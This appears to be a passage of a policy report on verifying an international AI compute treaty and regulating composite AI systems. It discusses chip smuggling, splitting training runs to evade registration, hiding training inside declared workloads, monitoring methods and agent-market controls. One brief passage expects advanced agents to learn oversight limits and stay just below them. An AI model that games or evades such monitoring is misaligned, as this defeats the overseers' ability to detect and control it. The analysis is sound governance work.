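Large clusters are easy to find because they need so much electricity and cooling. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and the cooling equipment they need looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and they acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis. They also warn that if a government hid a site, inspectors couldn't fully rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

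For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the registration dates fall just before the cluster could reach the banned amount of compute. The dates fit the limit on retraining existing models much less well, because that limit is ten times lower. A hundred H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in 12 days, nearly three months before the authorities expect to register them. The dates also conflict with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to declare every cluster above the reporting threshold. The implementation plan expects small clusters to take up to two years. Unless the article gives small clusters a longer deadline, many governments would break it without meaning to.

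Smuggling is the best evidence of how chips go missing in practice. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. Even 100,000 of them in one data centre could reach the banned amount of compute in under three hours.

American prosecutors have uncovered only part of this trade. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases involving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and notes that the agency policing the trade has a fraction of the money. By 1 December there were five, according to *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026). At the draft's price of about $31,000 per chip, 100,000 H100s would be worth $3.1 billion, several times the value of the chips in the four cases. If the estimate is right,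 most smuggled chips have not led to a prosecution.

Chip sellers may know more about diversion than prosecutors do. In November, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the US Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after evidence emerged that they were diverting chips, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Their letter doesn't establish that Nvidia did anything wrong.

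These failures don't show that treaty tracking would fail, because export controls mostly check the buyer at the time of sale, while the treaty would track the chip afterwards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that governments could put in place in about a year to verify where a chip is after a sale, who is using it and what for.

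But smuggled chips may go undeclared, because an owner who declares them admits to a crime and a government that does so admits to having benefited from it. The draft allows governments to pay owners who hand in chips or house them in a monitored site, but payment won't attract many people who expect to be prosecuted. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would probably bring in more, though the United States might find it hard to reward people who bought smuggled chips.

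A hidden stock of chips would matter less over time if tracking of new chips worked, because chips typically last only a few years and their owner couldn't replace them. Better training methods work against this, because they let the remaining chips do more.

### The line at 16 chips

In the draft, a "covered chip cluster" is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. The threshold is a compromise between how much training such a set could do and how small a set inspectors could hope to find.

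Chips count as one cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
- they are networked to work on something together.

Three ordinary servers in one building, each with eight H100s, are therefore a covered cluster even if they aren't connected. Almost no internet connection outside a data centre reaches 25 gigabits per second, so two neighbours with gaming computers won't form a cluster by accident.

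The owner of a covered cluster would keep the chips but would have to house them in a site that inspectors can visit. A large data centre could usually stay where it is. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would generally have to move into a bigger site, where their owners could use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Each government would keep a register of the chips by type, number and location, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had seen them destroyed, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap.

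The draft exempts smaller sets and asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone is collecting chips. Registering every chip would close this gap but would affect many people who own just one or two.

### Many clusters below the line

A developer could split a large number of chips into sets that are each too small to register, and train one model on all of them. This is a composite of hardware, like the composites of models in the last section. The third condition already forbids it because the chips are working together. But an inspector who found one set would see a lawful number of chips and might not be able to prove that they were part of anything larger.

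The draft's 25-gigabit figure was chosen when slower connections seemed impractical for large training runs. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange much less data. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated how far these methods could go and concluded that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware below every proposed registration line.

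The cost rises steeply with the size of the run. A small company could afford the hardware for a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but hardware for a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost billions of dollars. Rahman estimates that a run at the EU's threshold would cost about three times as much as it would in a single data centre, and part of the computation is wasted because the separate groups diverge. No company would choose this for commercial reasons, but under a ban a developer might pay the extra if the model were worth enough.

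These results are projections. The largest public run of this kind trained a model with 72 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Rahman is fairly confident that such training can cross the thresholds but much less certain about the figures above 10²⁶. The conclusion matters most for MIRI's draft, because the public run already used about half of the draft's limit.

MIRI responded by adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to the definition. The original counted only computing speed, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a set below the speed threshold could hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can. The new definition has little effect on ordinary users, since research workstations and standard eight-chip servers fall well below its limits.

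MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says that the change "closes the distributed training loophole" and nearly doubles the cost of evasion. Rahman puts the increase at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and says that evasion remains possible. In both accounts, a developer would need about five times as many sites. The extra sites probably matter more than the added cost, because each one needs staff, deliveries and maintenance, any of which may expose the operation.

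Verification would have to rely heavily on other measures. Rahman recommends a chip register with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections at short notice, like the 18 a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites. Finding a single set could lead inspectors to the rest. Rahman rates whistleblower schemes as highly effective against private groups but not against states, whose employees are harder for a foreign scheme to reach. Monitoring internet traffic is rated very low against both, because almost all traffic is encrypted and the amounts involved look ordinary.

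MIRI thinks these measures together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret, partly because it would need technicians at tens of thousands of sites. This argument is persuasive for the largest models but weakest near the limit in MIRI's draft, because a run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would need far fewer sites and people.

### Checking what declared chips do

At a declared site, inspectors know how many chips there are and need to find out whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. One approach is to account for the computation. The operator lists everything the chips did, the inspectors check the list, and then they ask whether the unexplained time would have been enough for a violation. To rule one out, they need

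unexplained share < limit ÷ (chips × speed × time)

A site with 10,000 H100s running at half their full 8-bit speed, or 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent of that. To rule out a run at the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, they would have to account for 99.97 per cent. At a site with 100,000 chips, the share left unaccounted for would have to be ten times smaller in each case. So methods that are right 95 or even 99 per cent of the time are not enough by themselves.

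**Re-running sampled work** could come close to this standard. The operator records each piece of work as it happens, and inspectors repeat a random sample to check that the results match. If 0.3 per cent of the records are false, inspectors need about 1,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.03 per cent are false, they need about 10,000. This method works only if the operator can't change the records afterwards, and it can't detect work the operator left out of them.

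Re-running also exposes the most valuable secrets, since the inspectors' computer needs the code, the data and the model's parameters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

**Power measurements** reveal much less. They show whether chips are on and how hard they are working, but not the contents of the computation. Electricity companies already meter whole sites, so rough measurements are available now. Telling AI training from weather simulation or other heavy computing is harder, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rates for power-based methods in April 2026.

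Programs that combine power readings with other signals, such as network traffic and memory use, have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, ten of them forbidden, and the program is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 500 innocent ones. The flags would help an inspector decide where to look first, but they wouldn't be enough to accuse anyone.

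More recent research deals with operators who misreport their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks declared work against measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, including cases where someone hid training inside work declared as serving users. Hidden training is the right case to test for a treaty, but a method that works on one type of chip would still have to work across a whole data centre.

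**Network traffic** can help distinguish training from inference because training usually moves far more data between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with the operator's records. Someone would still have to examine the records to decide whether the work was allowed.

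Inspectors could also limit the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. Text takes very little bandwidth. A group producing 100,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, would send out just 3.2 megabits a second.

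Training methods that need less communication weaken this idea but don't defeat it. Rahman finds that distributed training becomes far more expensive when connections are much slower than ordinary broadband, and inspectors control the cables at a declared site. The bigger weakness is that a single group of chips can do a lot of training on its own. Under the draft's assumptions, 128 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in nine days without sending anything out, so the limit would obstruct a large pre-training run but allow forbidden post-training.

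**On-chip mechanisms** could count operations directly. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner may be able to alter them. A stronger design adds a secure processor that monitors the AI chip and shuts it down if it exceeds its allowance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have it. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful and think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

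Chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering a signal from a known server. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal takes 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. That can sometimes confirm which country the chip is in without revealing the building. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip and is worthless if someone extracts it.

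A device inside a chip could in principle monitor everything the chip does. Governments would also worry about who controls the device, since the draft allows remote switches that let the Executive Council disable chips. A military would be reluctant to depend on hardware that a rival could help turn off.

**Inspectors and cameras** need no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that with inspectors on site, hiding an unapproved training run would be like trying to take off without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is reasonable for a large run at a declared data centre, but it is less reassuring for small runs and doesn't apply to undeclared sites.

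Scher and Thiergart conclude that most verification methods need years of development, but that physical access can often substitute for them. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to be more intrusive than one signed in five years. Under the draft, chips must stay off if nobody can verify their use, which protects the treaty but could leave a country with billions of dollars of idle hardware. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring, but because the automatic methods are the least mature, these sensitive sites might be checked less well than any others.

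All these methods mainly detect training. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. To check for dangerous work, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes running classifiers over users' prompts and models' tool calls and outputs. It also proposes that inspectors review logs of training data, where programs that recognise AI-written text could help reveal distillation.

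### Customer checks and usage logs

Cloud companies and AI providers already record much of what a treaty body would want to know. A cloud company's billing records show which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. An AI provider's logs show which account used a model and usually include the prompts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud billing records as usable now, although they don't cover companies that own their chips.

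Records are more useful if the provider knows who the customer is. "Know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would make providers check a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. The revoked US order of 2023 required similar checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Checking only a customer's address would miss foreign ownership. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners.

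Customer checks fit training better than inference because a large training run involves a big customer and a long contract, whereas AI providers receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern the use of AI and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. These checks also don't cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because no provider keeps a log.

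The main objection is privacy. Reading what people ask an AI is much more intrusive than counting the chips in a data centre, since they may ask about their health, legal problems or politics. A government could use logs of these questions to find its critics, and under a treaty a foreign government might ask to see the logs too.

One reply is that cloud companies can measure usage without looking at customers' data or code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such proposal, in which they add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. Many AI companies also already scan conversations for misuse, so some of the intrusion exists without a treaty.

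The reply works well for large training runs, where the rule limits the amount of computation. It works less well for inference, because a hospital and a weapons programme might use the same number of tokens. Counting could still identify a few very heavy users for closer inspection, and a court or an independent body could decide when anyone may read the contents. That would protect most people's privacy but miss dangerous work that needs little computation.

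Usage logs help most in detecting distillation through a paid service. Anthropic used them to detect its rivals' distillation campaigns, which no chip inspector would have noticed. But the logs don't cover the student model's training, which may take place on a few unregistered chips.

A composite system is much harder to detect. Suppose the engineering firm with the cracking alloy rents its three models from three providers. Each provider receives ordinary questions about metals. If the providers pooled their records, they would learn that one firm uses three AI services, as many firms do. The only record of how the parts fit together is in the firm's own scaffold, which may run on an office computer.

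The table summarizes these methods on the assumption that each one works as its designers intend. That assumption is optimistic for on-chip counters and re-running.

| Method | Large pre-training | Small post-training | Distillation through a paid service | Heavy inference | Composite system across several providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Site, but not its purpose | Nothing | Nothing | Large sites, but not their purpose | Nothing |
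| Chip register and inspections | Who has enough chips | Only at declared sites | Student's training, at declared sites | The chips, but not the task | Each declared site separately |
| Power and network measurements on site | Probably | Uncertain | Student's training, uncertain | Probably, but not the task | Each site's share |
| Re-running sampled work | Yes, if recorded | Yes, with enough samples | Student's training and its data | Yes, if recorded | Each part separately |
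| On-chip counters | Amount of computation | Amount of computation | Amount, but not the teacher | Amount, but not the task | Each chip's share |
| Cloud customer checks and billing | Yes, on rented chips | Rarely stands out | Rarely stands out | Amount, on rented chips | One provider's share |
| AI providers' usage logs | Nothing | Only through the provider's own fine-tuning service | Often, from the pattern of requests | Use of that provider's models | One provider's share |

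## Rules that could reach the assembled system

Most existing and proposed limits apply to one model at a time, so an inspector who discovered a composite system might find that it broke no rule. Lawmakers have faced similar problems because people can make a chemical weapon from ordinary industrial chemicals, or a working pistol from a box of parts that isn't yet a gun.

Suppose a treaty forbids any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and any model that can break into a well-defended test network without human help. A security firm connects four models, each trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to a library of ordinary network tools, and uses the combined system to look for weaknesses in its customers' networks. Each model fails the break-in test alone, but the system passes. Read literally, the treaty allows this, because both prohibitions apply only to models.

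### Purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans weapons that people can make from chemicals that industry uses every day. Under the definition published by the OPCW, the international organisation that carries out the convention, every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control.

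Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The convention also has three lists of chemicals, known as schedules, but they only identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. The ban therefore covers a new poison even if it is on none of the lists.

The definition also covers unassembled weapons. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that each component counts as a chemical weapon, even when stored separately from the others. A state therefore can't escape the ban by keeping the chemical in one warehouse and the shells in another.

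To prove a breach, an accuser has to show what somebody intended, or that the type or amount of chemical doesn't fit the stated purpose. The amount is usually easier to prove. For example, an accuser could point to a factory that needs 5 tonnes of an ingredient for pesticide but holds 500.

The weakness is in verification. Feakes (2002) explains in *Evaluating the CWC verification system* that international inspectors mainly monitor the listed chemicals, and that their sampling equipment at the time could detect only those. Governments were supposed to police other chemicals themselves, but more than half of the members hadn't told the OPCW what laws they had passed to do so. Some governments tried to limit the whole convention to the listed chemicals.

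The convention has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, in which one member asks inspectors to visit any site in another. Feakes warned that the longer members went without requesting one, the harder it would be politically to do so. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had ever requested one. The OPCW can still use less confrontational investigations, which members have requested, including in Syria and Britain. But a purpose rule is hard to enforce if governments don't want to accuse each other.

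Nonproliferation eLearning's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* says the Syrian civil war showed that a government can give up its nerve agents and still wage chemical warfare with industrial chlorine. The criterion covers chlorine meant for an attack, which counts as a chemical weapon under the convention, but that chlorine looks exactly like chlorine meant for a water treatment plant.

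A purpose rule for AI would forbid any combination of models and tools that somebody intends for a prohibited use. It would cover a criminal group that collected the same four models to rob banks, even before the group connected them, but it would not cover the security firm, whose work is protective.

If the treaty is meant to prevent attacks, that is the right result. But if its drafters fear that somebody will steal such a system or that it will act in ways its owner never intended, the firm's good intentions don't help much. A purpose rule therefore suits a treaty against misuse much better than a treaty that limits capability.

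The test of quantities is also weaker for software, since a second copy is almost free to make and needs no warehouse. Inspectors could instead look at how much somebody uses a system. A firm with 20 customers that ran its system against 3,000 networks would have as much to explain as the pesticide factory. Inspectors might still accuse the wrong people, such as a researcher who keeps attack tools to study them.

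### Splitting: the American law on cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, as Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324* explains. Someone with $27,000 could try to avoid the report by making three deposits of $9,000. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, section 5324 of title 31, makes that a crime if the person does it "for the purpose of evading" the report. The section also prohibits attempting this, helping someone else do it, or causing a bank not to file a required report.

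Prosecutors don't have to show that any single deposit was unlawful, only that the defendant's purpose was to evade the report. They also had to prove wilfulness until Congress removed that requirement in 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033*. Purpose can still be difficult to prove. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday because that is what the shop takes in a week has committed no offence, but the bank records may look much like an offender's.

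The law can also punish people whose money is legal, as the defence lawyer Combs (2026) notes in *§ 5324*. Someone who splits up honest savings to avoid paperwork has broken it. This is harsh, but a reporting system wouldn't be much use if anyone could avoid it by splitting a deposit.

Drafters could adapt this idea to AI in two ways. An **aggregation rule** would add up the training computation of all the models in a system, whatever the developer's purpose. The security firm's four models total 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule would cover its system. The rule would not cover a system made from four copies of one model, because the copies need only one training run. A hospital that connected four models of the same size to transcribe, translate, summarise and file its doctors' notes would also exceed the limit.

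A rule that counted the computation used on each task would treat four copies of one model and four different models alike. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, each of these models has about 158 billion parameters and uses about 3.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If one attempt to break into a network takes 10 million tokens, it uses 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same models would use about as much to translate 75 long novels, so the amount of computation doesn't show which of the two they were doing.

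A **ban on splitting**, which would forbid dividing up work in order to stay below a threshold, would be closer to the American law. The security firm would violate it if records showed that the firm had planned a single model of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then switched to four smaller ones after a lawyer mentioned the treaty. It would not be a violation if the firm had chosen four models because they were cheaper, even though the resulting system would be identical.

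This kind of ban would probably work best against a developer who divides one training run among several cloud companies so that none of them has to report it. This is much like splitting a deposit among banks to avoid a reporting requirement, and the companies' billing records would show the pattern. The ban shouldn't apply to a developer who just trains a smaller model, since a threshold is meant to encourage that. In practice, though, a developer who is evading the threshold can easily write a memo claiming that it made its choice to save money.

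### Ready assembly: the gun kit case

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to have a licence, check their buyers and put serial numbers on their guns. When companies began to sell kits that people could assemble at home, some claimed that the Act didn't apply because a kit wasn't a gun. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, issued a rule extending the Act's requirements to kits that people could readily complete. The US Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

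To meet the Act's two-part test, an object must be a "weapon", and it must be able to fire, be designed to fire, or be something that "may readily be converted" to do so. To decide what "readily" means, ATF considers the time, ease, expertise and equipment needed to finish the gun, and whether any missing parts are available.

ATF gave a kit called "Buy Build Shoot" to someone who had never seen it before, and that person made a pistol in 21 minutes with common tools and YouTube videos. The court compared the kit with a starter gun, which the Act lists as a weapon and which an untrained person can convert to fire bullets in less than an hour. Because the kit took no more work than that, the court treated it as a weapon too, without requiring proof of what the buyer or seller intended.

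The weakness of this approach is that the line is unclear. The court compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. It didn't have to say where the line fell, because the challengers had argued that the Act covered no kits at all. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, worried that an honest seller might not know which kits the Act covers. He was somewhat reassured that many of the penalties apply only to people who knew they were breaking the law. Justice Sotomayor thought the worry was unfounded, partly because manufacturers can ask ATF to classify a product before they sell it.

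A similar rule for AI would work well against somebody who sold the four models, the tool library and a set-up program as one package. An inspector could give the package to an ordinary programmer and see whether the resulting system passed the break-in test by the end of the afternoon, so the seller couldn't avoid the rule by leaving the last step to the customer.

The rule alone wouldn't cover the security firm, though. The Gun Control Act already covers finished guns, and "readily" extends it to unfinished ones. The treaty in the example covers only models, not finished systems, so its drafters would first have to forbid the assembled system and then extend the ban to the kit used to build it.

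The rule would also miss parts that come from separate sellers. ATF accepts that the Act doesn't let it regulate triggers or barrels sold alone. Similarly, someone could get models from four companies, tools from a fifth and instructions from an online forum, and none of those suppliers would have sold a kit.

Ordinary AI products are at greater risk of being covered by mistake than ordinary tools are under the gun law. The word "weapon" keeps industrial tools and toy guns out of the Act, even if they fire something, because they aren't made for combat. A general-purpose model has no single intended use that could exclude it in the same way. Assembly is also getting easier. If an AI coding agent can write the connecting software in ten minutes, many collections of capable models could be turned into a forbidden system that quickly, and the word "readily" no longer separates the dangerous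 collections from the rest.

Another technique from American gun law may help. The law treats the frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism, as a gun in itself. The closest equivalent in AI is the orchestrator, which directs the other models. Regulating orchestrators would affect far fewer products than regulating every part, and drafters could limit the rule to orchestrators that direct models above a certain size. But an orchestrator can be a small model or a short program, so people could write their own. Tomašev and colleagues also think general intelligence might emerge from a network of agents with no central orchestrator.

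### Testing systems instead of models

The most direct solution is to apply the capability test to the finished system. California's governor suggested something like this when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he asked whether a threshold should depend on a model's cost and computation, or whether California should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

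The table shows how this compares with the other rules. It assumes that each rule stands alone and that inspectors know all the facts.

| Situation | Aggregation rule | Purpose rule | "Readily assembled" rule | Test of the finished system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The security firm's system | Covers it | Misses it | Covers it only if the treaty also bans finished systems | Covers it |
| The same, with four copies of one model | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it only if the treaty also bans finished systems | Covers it |
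| A package of the same parts, not yet connected | Misses it | Misses it, unless the seller intends misuse | Covers it | Misses it until somebody assembles it |
| A criminal group's system that fails the test | Depends on its models | Covers it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The hospital's four connected models | Covers it wrongly | Leaves it alone | May cover it wrongly | Leaves it alone |

Testing the finished system works best when someone has built something capable. It also leaves most harmless software alone, because that software can't do what the rule forbids. But it has all the usual problems of testing, above all that a test may understate what a system can do.

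Testing systems also takes much more work than testing models. With 50 permitted models, there are 230,300 ways to choose four, and each set of four can be given different tools and connected in different ways. No agency could test all of these systems in advance, so the duty to test would have to fall on whoever assembles a system.

Systems also change. The security firm might add a tool, or one of its suppliers might update a model without the firm doing anything. A workable rule would require a new test after specified changes, such as a new model, a tool that gives the system access to something new, or a large increase in how long the system works on each task. The rule should apply before anyone uses the system, not only before a sale, since the security firm may never sell it.

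SB 1047 took a step in this direction by defining a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned by less than a set amount, and a copy "combined with other software". The last item presumably kept a covered model within the bill when somebody put it inside a larger product. It set no minimum for the other software, so adding a spelling checker would have been enough, but this did little harm because the bill covered the model anyway.

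The clause wouldn't cover the security firm, because its models are all too small. Drafters could extend it to any model combined with other software, but the rule would then cover much of the software industry.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 contained a more promising idea, which Pistillo and Villalobos mention in a footnote. It covered models trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Drafters could apply the same comparison to systems and forbid any combination that performed as well as a forbidden model, without having to count its parts. But the draft relied on general benchmarks, and a system can be mediocre on those and still be very good at breaking into networks, so the treaty would need to compare systems on the abilities it is meant to limit.

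**The EU's AI Act** applies its duties for the most capable AI to models, while its rules for systems depend mainly on what people use them for, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit. The security firm could be subject to neither, because its models are below the computation threshold and checking a company's network is probably not one of the listed uses.

The EU could close this gap by applying its test of "high-impact capabilities" to systems as well as models. The Commission can already take a model's tools into account, so this would extend its current approach. The EU would have to decide who is responsible when one company supplies the models and another connects them. The company that connects them seems the better choice, because a supplier can't know everything its customers will build.

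### Duties on the company

A regulator can avoid arguments about what counts as a model or a system by placing the duty on the company. The security firm would then have to know what all its AI can do, alone or in combination, and report anything that passes the test.

A company-level duty could require the firm to record how the parts of its system fit together, which none of its suppliers can see, and to show that record to an auditor. It would also make the rules harder to avoid by relabelling a product, since the duty wouldn't depend on the label.

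Deciding which companies to include is difficult. California's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a security firm with 40 employees would be far below that. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford to train a very large model, but a poor guide to which can connect four existing ones. A threshold based on AI spending would be more accurate, although it would include many companies that only run customer service chatbots.

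A company could also split into four subsidiaries that each operate one model and buy services from the others. To cover this, a rule would have to count companies under common ownership together, but even then it wouldn't cover four independent companies with a contract between them.

Tomašev and colleagues see company law as a useful precedent. When employees together cause harm that no one of them caused alone, a court can hold the company responsible without dividing the blame among them. They suggest something similar for groups of AI agents. This should work for the four subsidiaries, which have an owner. It is less clear how it would work for agents whose owners never agreed to form a group.

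### Controls on networks of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes regulating the environment where agents interact. Agents would trade services in a controlled online market, connected to the open internet only through monitored links.

Suppose the four models in the example are agents with four different owners. To enter the market, each agent needs a permanent digital identity tied to a person or company, and so does any agent it creates. Each registers a role, such as "data analyst" or "code executor", which determines what tools and information it can use. The code executor's requests to agents in other parts of the market have to go through a gateway that overseers can watch. A record that nobody can alter lists each request and the agent that made it.

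The market would also have automatic limits. If a group of agents suddenly did much better on tests, created new agents very quickly or took over a large share of the computing power, the market could isolate the group and restrict its resources. Smaller warning signs might only make transactions slower or more expensive. The market could also require agents to deposit money before taking on risky work, which they would lose if they behaved badly.

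These controls handle composite systems better than most alternatives because they apply to connections and results, so nobody has to predict which combination will be dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of separate agents might be easier to govern than a single powerful model, since overseers can watch messages between agents more easily than they can interpret what happens inside a model.

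However, the controls work only on agents that use the market. The security firm could run all four models on its own servers instead. Safety checks take time and money, so owners of less careful agents would have a reason to stay out, and governments would probably have to require agents that do certain kinds of work to use the market.

A completely closed market would also be of little use. A market's value comes from agents doing things in the real world, and every connection that lets them do so could also let something dangerous out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They would have people approve important actions, but acknowledge that there might be far too many actions for people to check.

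They also expect advanced agents to learn where the limits are and stay just below them, so they recommend that overseers keep some triggers secret, as financial auditors do. Secret triggers are sensible for choosing whom to investigate but harder to accept in a treaty, because a government can't fairly be in breach of a limit it wasn't allowed to know. A treaty could use secret triggers to start an inspection and published ones to decide whether somebody had broken the rules.

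Somebody also has to run the market's identity register and its off switch, and whoever controls these could use them against competitors. The United States and China would each be reluctant to let the other run them. National markets with common standards might be more acceptable, but agents that work across borders would then need both countries to cooperate. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are still incomplete proposals.

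### How to leave ordinary software alone

Software developers spend most of their time connecting programs to each other. A phone that uses one model to recognise speech and another to translate it is a composite system, and so is an email service with a spam filter and a writing assistant. Any rule broad enough to cover every dangerous assembled system may also cover these products. Compliance would then be expensive for developers, and the regulator would receive a very large number of reports about harmless products.

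The simplest reply is that an AI treaty could exempt some uses, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for industry, medicine and research. But a chemical plant needs different equipment for different products, while a general-purpose AI system can switch from a permitted task to a forbidden one when given a new instruction. The security firm and an attacker with the same system would both claim an exemption for defensive work.

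One of the convention's exemptions offers a better model. A factory may produce a dangerous chemical as an unavoidable by-product without counting as a weapons facility, as long as the chemical is no more than 3 per cent of its output and the factory remains subject to declaration and inspection. An AI treaty could likewise exempt the security firm from the ban but require the firm to register the system, protect it from theft and let inspectors see how people use it.

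Size floors exempt anyone below a certain scale. The convention excludes some facilities that can make less than 1 tonne of certain chemicals a year. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, from the US Commerce Department, uses a much higher floor, 200 tonnes, for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The difference is reasonable, because a tonne of a chemical with hardly any peaceful use is more worrying than a tonne of an ordinary industrial one. Drafters of an AI agreement could likewise set a lower floor for systems with access to dangerous tools.

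Small amounts of computation can do a lot of damage, though. A floor of 10²¹ FLOP of inference a month would let a small office process about 3 billion tokens with models of the size in the example. At 10 million tokens per attempt, the security firm's system could try to break into more than 300 networks a month and still be exempt. A floor also gives people a reason to split their work, so it would need a ban on splitting.

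Tests of effect answer the objection most directly. If the treaty forbids only systems that pass the break-in test, the phone and the email service remain legal, however many models they contain. But their developers may not know that until somebody runs the test, and making every software company run it would bring back the burden the rule was meant to avoid. Developers near the limit would have the same problem as Kavanaugh's honest gun seller, made harder because their products may change every week. An agency could classify systems in advance, as ATF does with guns, but it would have to work much faster than agencies usually do.

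Combining these rules would probably work better than using any one alone. Drafters could use a size floor and a list of risky tools to decide who has to test, and the test result to decide which systems are forbidden. Purpose would then mainly affect how severely a violator is treated. Phones and email services would mostly be exempt, and the security firm would have to test its system because of the tools it uses. An attacker who stayed below the floor and avoided the listed tools would still escape the testing requirement, so the agency would need the power to order a test when it had good reason to suspect such an attacker.

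### When nobody assembled the system

All of this assumes that somebody put the system together. Suppose instead that the four agents belong to four companies, and one agent starts buying help from the other three because they are cheap and reliable. After a few months the group can break into the test network. The companies might not notice, because the three suppliers see only a paying customer and the customer sees only a completed task.

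Rules on purpose, splitting and kits would not apply here, because nobody had a forbidden purpose, tried to evade anything or sold a kit. A test of the finished system would show what the group can do, but nobody has a duty to run it, because nobody knows the system exists. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", in which many participants contribute to a result and no single one is fully responsible for it.

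Treating the group as a company would give a court someone to hold responsible. But unlike a company, an accidental group has no founders or registered name, and its members may change every hour, so the court would first have to decide which agents belonged to it. If the court included every agent that had contributed anything, it might hold a weather service responsible for giving one of the four agents a forecast.

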